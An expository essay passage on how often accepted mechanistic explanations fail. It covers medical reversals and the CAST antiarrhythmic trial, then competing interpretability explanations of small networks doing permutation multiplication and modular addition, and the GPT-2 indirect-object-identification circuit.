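### How drugs were discovered

Some researchers judge mechanistic explanations by how many drugs have come from them. In target-based discovery, chemists choose a protein and look for molecules that act on it. In phenotypic discovery, they test molecules on cells or animals for a useful effect, without first choosing a protein.

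Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years and concluded that only 9.4 per cent of approved small-molecule drugs came from target-based tests. Sadri adds that even these drugs work partly by affecting proteins other than their targets, and that researchers unknowingly selected for those effects when they kept the molecules that worked best in animals and people.

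*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) seems to contradict this, attributing 78 of 113 drugs (69 per cent) to target-based approaches. But it covers only first-in-class drugs (the first of their kind) that US regulators approved between 1999 and 2013, while Sadri's total includes many drugs from before anyone could isolate a target protein. The 2014 analysis also includes biologics (large molecules such as antibodies), which account for 33 of its 78 target-based drugs.

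Both counts concern how drugs were discovered, which is a poor guide to whether anyone understands how they work. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, and pharmacologists now know in detail how it stops bacteria from building their cell walls. Imatinib and OTS964 both came from searches for kinase inhibitors, but researchers were right about imatinib's target and wrong about OTS964's.

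### Established practices that failed a trial

Counts of medical reversals are more relevant to the question because they cover practices that doctors had already accepted. A reversal occurs when a trial finds an established practice no better than an older or less intensive one. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* summarises the best-known count, which Vinay Prasad and colleagues published in 2013. They read ten years of articles in one leading medical journal. In 27 per cent of the articles, researchers re-examined an established practice, and 40 per cent of those articles contained evidence for reversing it.

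Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) extended this work in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* and found 396 reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* applied a similar method to cancer research and found 64. The reversal rate in each case depends heavily on which total the count is divided by.

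| Reversals | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 396 | 7,036 articles of all kinds | 6% |
| 396 | 3,017 randomised trials | 13% |
| 396 | 1,644 randomised trials of established practices | 24% |
| 64 | 1,542 randomised cancer trials | 4% |
| 64 | 495 randomised trials of established cancer practices | 13% |

The third and fifth rows are the most useful because they exclude trials of new treatments, which cannot reverse an established practice. Prasad's 40 per cent is also a share of articles about established practices. It may be higher than the 24 per cent because Prasad's study covered a single journal and was not limited to randomised trials.

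Official advice changes much less often. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* compares successive versions of 129 guidelines and finds only 11 recommendations that the same society later reversed without offering a replacement. A guideline typically contains many recommendations, so these must be a small share. The rest weren't necessarily right, since the societies may have had no new evidence about most of them.

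A reversal also doesn't always count against a mechanism. In one trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues include, staff in some intensive care units wore gloves and gowns for every contact with a patient. Patients in those units picked up resistant bacteria about as often as patients in the other units, but this doesn't show that bacteria can't travel on hands and clothes. In another trial they include, dieters with activity trackers lost 3.5 kilograms over two years and those without them lost 5.9, which is little evidence about how exercise affects weight.

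Some reversals do provide evidence about the mechanism. Doctors used to treat bowel cancer that had spread to the liver by delivering chemotherapy into the liver's artery, so that the tumours would receive a higher dose. In a trial of 290 patients, median survival was 14.7 months with this method and 14.8 months with an ordinary drip. A later review of several trials found that the direct method shrank more tumours but did not help patients live longer. Doctors were apparently right that the tumours would receive a higher dose, but wrong to assume that this would prolong survival.

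### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

The best-known reversal of this kind concerns heart attacks, which damage the heart muscle and can disturb the electrical signals that keep it beating regularly. Many survivors have ventricular extra beats, in which one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts before it has filled. By the 1980s doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly.

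This had a plausible mechanism. An extra beat can develop into ventricular fibrillation, in which the chambers quiver and stop pumping blood. Encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats very effectively, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

Doctors were relying on a surrogate measure, which researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. Surrogates save a lot of time. A portable recorder can count a patient's extra heartbeats in a day, but researchers may have to follow more than a thousand patients for months or years to detect a difference in deaths.

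The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, counted deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine to see whether any of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent. Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, in which the researchers randomly gave them either the drug that had worked or a placebo.

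The drug had therefore already suppressed the extra beats in everyone in the comparison, as the explanation predicted. The only remaining question was whether suppressing them would keep people alive.

The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90 per cent on the drugs and 95 per cent on placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance in fewer than one trial in a thousand. The drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats, which they were meant to prevent, with 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

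A surrogate can mislead in two ways. It may be a sign of the danger without causing it, as MELK is a sign of fast-growing tumours. Extra beats might only indicate a badly damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do little good because the damage would remain. The treatment may also affect the outcome in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signals in the heart, and in damaged muscle a slowed signal can travel in a loop and set off a lethal rhythm.

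If extra beats were only a sign of damage and the drugs did nothing but suppress them, about equal numbers would have died in each group. The additional deaths in the drug group show that the drugs themselves caused harm. CAST cannot show whether the extra beats are also dangerous, because the drugs might have prevented a few deaths by suppressing them while causing many more.

The researchers continued with moricizine, changing the trial to enrol patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems, who presumably had more to gain (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped this part early too, because moricizine increased deaths in the first two weeks and showed no sign of helping later. Three drugs had now suppressed the beats without saving lives, so the result was hard to blame on one badly chosen drug.

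### What the choice of denominator does

Famous cases like CAST and published failure rates can both mislead us about how often accepted explanations are wrong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose doctors accept 1,000 mechanistic explanations, of which 100 are wrong. Researchers have time to test 100 explanations. They concentrate on those they already doubt, and end up testing 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones. For simplicity, suppose also that every test gives the correct answer.

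Of the 1,000 accepted explanations, 100 are wrong, a failure rate of 10 per cent. The researchers test 100 of the 1,000 and overturn 40, so 60 wrong explanations remain in use. Someone who reads their trials will put the failure rate at 40 per cent, and someone who divides the 40 failures by all 1,000 explanations will put it at 4 per cent. A student whose textbook describes eight famous failures and two successes might guess 80 per cent. If the researchers had picked their 100 explanations at random, they would have found about ten wrong ones, giving an estimate close to the true rate.

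Real counts probably have the same problem. Researchers have more reason to test a practice in a trial when some doctors already doubt it, which would make rates like 24 and 40 per cent too high for practices in general. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' decisions about what to publish could also have affected their list, and editors at leading journals may prefer a surprising reversal to a confirmation. Historians likewise have more to write about the acid theory of ulcers than about the belief that insulin lowers blood sugar, which has held up for a century.

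Other biases make failures look rarer than they are. Researchers may never run trials of practices that everyone trusts, so mistakes about them go unnoticed. Companies also tend to publish their successes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite surveys in which 78 per cent of published trials reported a successful outcome, although most drugs fail.

Counting reversals also misses every wrong explanation of a treatment that works, such as the theory that anaesthetics act on fat. Somewhere between an eighth and two-fifths of the established practices that researchers chose to re-test appear to have failed, but the share of accepted mechanisms that are wrong could be lower or higher.

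### How far doctors should trust a mechanism

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, responded to such cases by ranking kinds of evidence. Randomised trials and systematic reviews of them usually come at the top, followed by studies that compare patients without randomly assigning treatment. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's widely used 2011 ranking puts "mechanism-based reasoning" on the lowest of its five levels.

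The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who helped write that ranking, uses the heart drugs to argue for putting trials above mechanisms. But Howick also thinks reasoning from mechanisms can sometimes justify a treatment. The chain from the treatment to an outcome that patients care about must be complete, with good evidence for each link. The reasoning must also allow for complexity, such as the body compensating for the treatment or the treatment having several effects at once.

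The case for encainide and flecainide met neither condition. Nobody had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths, and the argument left out what the drugs might do to damaged heart muscle. These conditions seem sensible, but they are easier to apply in hindsight. The missing step is often one that nobody has thought of, so a cardiologist in 1985 could have sincerely believed that the explanation was complete.

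Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a different standard in 2007. They argue that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires evidence both that two things are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Two things can be correlated because a third causes both, and evidence of a mechanism helps rule this out. A real mechanism can have little overall effect because another one cancels it out, and only a comparison of outcomes would reveal that.

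EBM+, a group of researchers that includes Parkkinen and colleagues, has turned this idea into practical advice. The group wants the people who write medical guidelines to assess evidence about mechanisms as explicitly as they assess trials. The use of encainide and flecainide would still have fallen short of this standard, because there was no evidence that patients who took them lived longer.

One objection to Russo and Williamson is that doctors were right to believe that ether causes unconsciousness long before anyone knew how. Defenders of their view answer that researchers need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A large, well-run trial can provide this evidence by ruling out other reasons for the correlation. This answers the objection, but it also means that where good trials exist, requiring evidence of a mechanism adds very little to requiring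 a trial.

Bennett Holman objects to Howick's use of the heart drugs as an example. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Holman regards the episode as a case of massive bias from drug company funding and concludes that it gives no good reason to prefer statistical evidence to mechanistic evidence. Holman is right that one episode cannot settle the general question, especially since companies can also bias trials. Still, a trial that counted deaths exposed the harm, and more research on how well the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats would not have.

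Mechanisms matter most when doctors have to apply a trial's results to people unlike its participants. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the results of CAST too broadly. The trial covered people who had survived a heart attack, but doctors extended its warning to people with other conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct evidence that flecainide harms them. If the drug kills by slowing signals through damaged muscle, the danger should depend on whether a patient has that kind of damage. Until someone runs trials in patients with these other conditions, doctors have to rely partly on an explanation of how the drug caused the deaths in CAST.

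## Small networks trained to multiply permutations

Researchers can run a very small neural network on every input it will ever receive, read all its weights, and change any of them. Even so, two careful explanations of the same kind of network turned out to be wrong or incomplete within two years.

### The task and the network

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects, such as a row of cards. Multiplying two permutations means doing one and then the other. If four cards lie in the order 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing the whole row then gives 4 1 2 3. The product is the single permutation that turns 1 2 3 4 into 4 1 2 3. The order matters, because reversing first and swapping afterwards gives 2 3 4 1. Mathematicians write ab for the product in which b is done first and then a.

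Five cards have 120 possible arrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs of permutations to multiply. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses a random 40 per cent of the pairs for training and the other 8,640 for testing. The test pairs are new combinations of permutations that also appear in training, so a network that had only memorised its training examples would fail. These networks memorise first, then suddenly start getting the new pairs right much later in training.

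The input tells the network which two of the 120 permutations to multiply, but nothing about what either does to the cards. Each neuron in the single hidden layer has one number, L(a), for each possible a and another, R(b), for each possible b. It adds the two and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result raises or lowers the score of every possible answer c:

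score of c = bias(c) + sum over neurons of [output weight(c) × ReLU(L(a) + R(b))]

The bias is a fixed amount for each c, and the network's answer is the c with the highest score. Researchers agree on this formula but disagree about what the numbers in it do together.

### The matrix explanation

A representation assigns a matrix, or grid of numbers, to every permutation, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. The simplest useful one assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Multiplying two odd permutations gives an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. Another representation uses five-by-five matrices, with a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation moves the card in place j to place i, and a 0 otherwise. Removing a part that is the same for every permutation leaves four-by-four matrices, called the standard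 representation. The sign and standard representations are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller ones.

In February 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and then chooses the c that maximises

tr[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)]

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace of a five-by-five permutation matrix is the number of cards that end up where they started. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab and every card returns to its starting place, so the trace is 5. For any other c, it is at most 3, because a permutation cannot move just one card. In the standard representation every trace is lower by one, so the right answer still has the highest trace.

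The proposal rested on four lines of evidence, mostly from one network with 128 hidden neurons. The network's scores closely followed the traces for the sign and standard representations, which together explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. The same two representations accounted for almost all the variation in the input weights and 94 per cent of the variation in the output weights. In the hidden layer, 7 neurons dealt only with the sign representation, 119 dealt only with the standard one and 2 were never active. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix ρ(ab) almost exactly by combining neurons.

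Their remaining evidence came from ablations. They measured the network's loss, an error score that is zero for perfect confidence in the right answer and about 4.8 for random guessing. The intact network's loss was 0.0000024. Removing the part of the hidden activity that corresponded to ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts that corresponded to ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone made no difference. Replacing the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

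This evidence covered every stage of the network and included interventions. Chughtai and colleagues made similar measurements on seven multiplication tasks, in both this design and transformers (the design behind most language models). They concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm.

### The coset explanation

Ten months later, a second group, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), reported in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that they had repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks of the same design on permutations of five objects, and 100 more on permutations of six. They noticed that the numbers L(a) and R(b) in a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, and that permutations with the same value were mathematically related.

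Six of the 24 permutations of four cards leave the last card where it is. Combining any two of these gives one of the six, so they form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of the first and last places gives six new permutations, all of which move the last card to the front. These six form a coset of the subgroup. There are four such cosets, one for each place the last card can go. Sorting the permutations by which card ends up in a particular place also divides them into cosets.

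For five cards, Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that helps to establish whether ab moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose that b, which acts first, moves this card to place k, and that a then moves whatever is in place m to place 1. The card reaches place 1 only if k and m are the same. The neuron's numbers are:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(a), if this place is m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
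| R(b), if this place is k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If b moves the card to place 2 and a moves the card in place 2 to the front, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron does not fire. If b moves the card to place 5 instead, the sum is 2 + 4 = 6, so the neuron fires and rules out every answer that moves the card in place 5 to place 1.

A zero output is less informative, because the neuron can output zero even when the card misses place 1. This happens if b moves the card to place 2 and a brings place 5 to the front, since the sum is −6 and ReLU turns it into zero. The network therefore needs other neurons to cover such cases, for instance one with all the signs reversed. A neuron of this kind compares two places and doesn't multiply matrices. The answers to all 25 questions of the form "does the card in place j go to place i?" identify the product.

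To find out how common these neurons were, the researchers compared each one with all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects. In more than 99 per cent of cases, the neuron's values clustered by coset to some degree, and in most cases almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that did not cluster left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. In the other two, accuracy fell only to 98 and 99 per cent.

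### Why the earlier evidence fitted both

Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation was equally consistent with cosets. Each entry in the five-by-five grids records whether a permutation moves a certain card to a certain place, which is the same as recording whether it belongs to a certain coset. The values of L(a) in the table depend only on which place the permutation a brings to the front, so each is a weighted sum of the entries in the top row of a's matrix. The values also average zero, so they lie entirely within the standard representation. The standard representation therefore explains 100 per cent of this neuron's input weights, although the neuron does not multiply matrices.

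The scores are ambiguous in the same way. The trace for a candidate c is the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts the cosets ab and c share will therefore produce scores that follow the traces.

A short calculation shows that the coset explanation also accounts for the measurements inside the hidden layer. Over all pairs of permutations, about 39 per cent of the variation in the example neuron's output depends on a alone, 39 per cent on b alone and 12 per cent on the product ab, with 11 per cent left over. Chughtai and colleagues had measured 40, 37, 11 and 12 per cent in their standard neurons. Under both explanations, the network's answer comes from the part that depends on ab, so removing that part should ruin the network.

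Some of the original evidence did not hold up. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the weights stored whole matrices or that the hidden layer multiplied them, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Chughtai's group had recovered the matrix ρ(ab) by combining neurons, but the answers to the 25 coset questions contain the same information, so recovering the matrix does not show that the network calculates with it.

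The clustering was the best evidence for distinguishing the two explanations. If a neuron helped multiply matrices, its weights could be any mixture of the sixteen matrix entries. Most mixtures would take many different values across the 120 permutations, so the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect only five.

### Interventions that did not discriminate

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset explanation by changing the networks and checking whether the effects matched its predictions. In one test, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −6 into 6 instead of zero. The example neuron would then output zero only when k and m were equal, so the network should improve. Average accuracy rose from 99.99 to 100 per cent, and the loss fell from about two millionths to less than a millionth of a millionth. The researchers called this "a very strange property" that the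 matrix explanation does not predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that could not be using cosets. These networks added numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are zero alone and the whole set, and neither gives useful cosets. The table shows the average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

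| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both L and R | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that tends to raise the sums | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that tends to lower the sums | 98% | 83.17% |

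Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both columns. The results therefore fit the coset explanation but were weak evidence for it, because a network without cosets would have passed the same tests. Sheltzer's team had used a similar control when it gave cancer drugs to cells that lacked the drugs' supposed target.

Wu and colleagues also worked out why the absolute value helps. ReLU(x) equals x/2 plus |x|/2. When the network adds up its neurons' outputs, the x/2 terms cancel, so only the absolute values affect the answer. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore just doubles the scores, which roughly squares the loss in a network that is already nearly perfect. In the networks that added modulo 53, the loss fell from 0.0711 to 0.0045, close to the 0.0051 that squaring would give.

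The matrix explanation met its first serious challenge within ten months, whereas the theory that anaesthetics act on fat lasted most of a century. But the conditions for testing it were about as favourable as they could be. The second group could train as many copies of the network as it liked and check every input, and mathematicians already understood the task completely. The group still wrote that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

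### What both groups had missed

In October 2024, Wu and colleagues argued that both groups had found real properties of individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. The coset explanation requires L and R to cancel when the card reaches the right place. Many sets of numbers would meet this requirement, and some would make a poor network. The explanation also leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the bias.

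The missing structure is what they call a ρ-set, a set of points that the matrices of a representation ρ only ever exchange with one another. For permutations of four cards, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron. Every permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. For five cards, the simplest large ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of points, b and b′, and all the neurons in a circuit share one direction, **a**. If x and y are the permutations to multiply and z is a possible answer, the circuit's score is

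score of z = −(sum over all pairs b, b′ of [b·ρ(z)b′ × ReLU(b·ρ(x)**a** − **a**·ρ(y)b′)])

where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

In terms of the cards, this means all 25 neurons use the same five values, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the earlier table. Each candidate answer has five neurons, one for each card, that lower its score if they fire. For the right answer, all five sums are zero, so none of these neurons fires. For a wrong answer, some sums are not zero, but the five sums add up to zero because the neurons share the same values. At least one sum is therefore positive, so its neuron fires and lowers the wrong answer's score. If each neuron had its own values, all the sums for a wrong answer could be negative, and then no neuron would lower its score.

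This account also explains why networks in the first study, by Chughtai and colleagues, learned the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 points and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 points and needs 100. Across all the representations, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learned the representation. This pattern is good evidence for the account because another group had collected the data for a different purpose.

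A single neuron's input weights have the ρ-set structure exactly when they have both properties that the earlier groups reported. So the matrix explanation was right about which representations the weights use but wrong about what the neurons do with them, while the coset explanation was mainly incomplete.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later supported part of this picture. It proved that in a similar network each neuron almost always ends training with a single irreducible representation, and that the neuron's three sets of weights take a simple form and line up with one another, much as Wu's group had observed. The proof assumes that the network uses squaring instead of ReLU and trains on every pair, and the theorem does not involve cosets. The result helps to explain why networks use representations at all,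 but not why ReLU networks learn ρ-sets.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than interventions, so they used compact proofs, a method Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less effort than checking every input. The researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy the network is certain to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, in which case the program should return a low number or zero.

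For the ρ-set explanation, the program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates this network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the next highest score. The margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so checking one pair is enough. The program then uses the weights to calculate the largest possible difference between the real network's scores and the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

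The researchers trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and compared the ρ-set program with brute force, which tries every pair of permutations. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds, about a third of the time, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, and a program based on cosets returned a guaranteed accuracy of zero for every network.

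Many of the failures had a clear cause. In some networks the neurons did not all share the same direction **a**, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. The ρ-set explanation seems right for about half of the networks, and the proofs helped its own proponents find where it fails. An experiment that measured only average performance could easily have missed these failures, since nearly all the networks gave the right answers.

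A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is in its favour, because the people who translate the explanation into a program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with the coset program. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the two goals of a compact proof also conflict, because shortening a proof tends to weaken its guarantee.

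Saving a second and a half has no practical value here, but trying every input is impossible for larger tasks. So far researchers have applied compact proofs mainly to toy problems. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) lists as examples finding the largest of several numbers, modular addition, and multiplication tasks like this one. It also explores whether crosscoders, which describe a network's activity as a set of features, could help extend the method.

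### The clock and the pizza

Explanations of modular addition have changed in a similar way. Hours on a clock face add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues concluded that a small transformer places each number on a circle and adds the angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Chughtai and colleagues presented their matrix algorithm as a generalisation of this algorithm, which uses rotations instead of permutations.

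Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a slightly different transformer seemed to use another method. Its attention was fixed, so it could not easily multiply its inputs. It appeared to take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. Pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the total from the slice of the circle, like a slice of pizza, that contains the midpoint.

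The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 3 and 9, although the totals differ. This gave the researchers a discriminating test. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle the network uses, the two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

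Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score that depends on how far apart a and b are. The network with fixed attention showed this dependence, and the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores. The apparently wrong clock formula still explained 75 per cent, so the 84.8 per cent reported for the matrix explanation is weaker evidence than it sounds.

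The network compensates for the weakness by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. With one circle it got 32.8 per cent of the answers right, and with three, 91.4 per cent. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task.

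Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both networks carry out one abstract algorithm. They based this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only 10 is in both cosets.

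A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate ones. Suppose a neuron's response rises and falls 11 times as its input goes once around the circle. Modulo 66, it responds identically to all multiples of 6, which form an exact coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, it responds almost identically to 0, 6 and 12, but its response gradually drifts at later multiples. In their theory, a network combines neurons with a few different rates so that only the right answer fits them all. They predicted that the number of rates needed would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments with clock, pizza and simpler networks matched this.

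The theory connects modular addition with Stander's work on permutations, and its prediction about the number of rates could have failed. But many different mechanisms can implement the same abstract algorithm. Two networks could both follow it and still make mistakes on different inputs, as networks using the clock and pizza formulas would. Predicting where a network is likely to fail would still require finding out which mechanism it uses.

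In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), an overlapping team of Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the network that Zhong's group had offered as an example of the clock. They found that the inputs to its neurons formed the same flat disc as in the pizza network. Across 703 trained networks, those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure from those with trainable attention. The team concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

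If that is right, the best-known explanation of modular addition was wrong about how the network combines its inputs. However, this comparison covered only networks with one hidden layer, and the two that Zhong and colleagues published behave differently. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means the scores depend less on the distance between a and b, the pizza network got 0.17 and the supposed clock got 0.85. Anyone who claims that the two work the same way has to explain that difference.

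*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives another description of the process, as a majority vote among neurons that each respond at a single frequency. This fits well with approximate cosets, but the study concerns simpler two-layer networks, so it does not settle whether a transformer with trainable attention ever adds angles.

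## The circuit for completing a sentence with the right name

A network trained to multiply permutations performs a single task, which mathematicians already know several ways to do. GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, learned to continue any text, and nobody knew beforehand what methods it used. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave what was then the most detailed explanation of how a language model performs an ordinary language task from start to finish.

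The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

The researchers measured this preference by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model computes for a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" was 3.56 higher than that of "John" on average, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

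### Detect, suppress, copy

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Every head adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the 144 heads account for most of the model's performance on this task, and these heads play seven different roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
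| Previous token | 2 | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Find the first "John" from the second |
| Induction | 4 | Find the first "John" by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the answer |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

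First, at the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John", collect this information and pass it to the name movers. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the answer.

The researchers worked backwards from the answer, using a version of activation patching called path patching. They copied one head's activity from a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change reach only the later components they chose. This showed which heads affected the answer directly, then which heads affected those heads, and so on.

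They also tested whether the name mover heads copy names. If so, passing a name through their weights should give the same name back. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The researchers also tested whether the information that the earlier heads pass to the S-inhibition heads is about the repeated name itself, as in "avoid John", or its position, as in "avoid the second name in the sentence". When they copied in activity from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different place, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Activity from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8 per cent of that effect, so the information is mainly about position. The S-inhibition heads also pass on some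 information about the name. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a formula for the logit difference in which position has more than twice the weight of the name.

### The three original tests

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit without the other heads by using mean ablation, which meant replacing each unwanted output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three different names. Averaging removes information that varies between those sentences, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Replacing the outputs with zero removes both kinds of information, and it gave noisy results.

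The first test measured faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the model's 3.56. The researchers did not ablate the MLP layers, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. The model could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed, so the circuit relies on parts that the explanation doesn't describe.

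Faithfulness is a weak test on its own. The researchers also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and a few other heads, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit.

They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. This happened when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads in one role. But the circuit was missing something important, because a search for the most damaging sets found some that left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's whole preference for the right name.

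The minimality test required every head to make a difference once certain other heads were removed. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. This shows that none was useless, but 1 per cent is a low threshold.

The researchers discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads had compensated for the loss, as other channels may do in mice bred without TREK-1.

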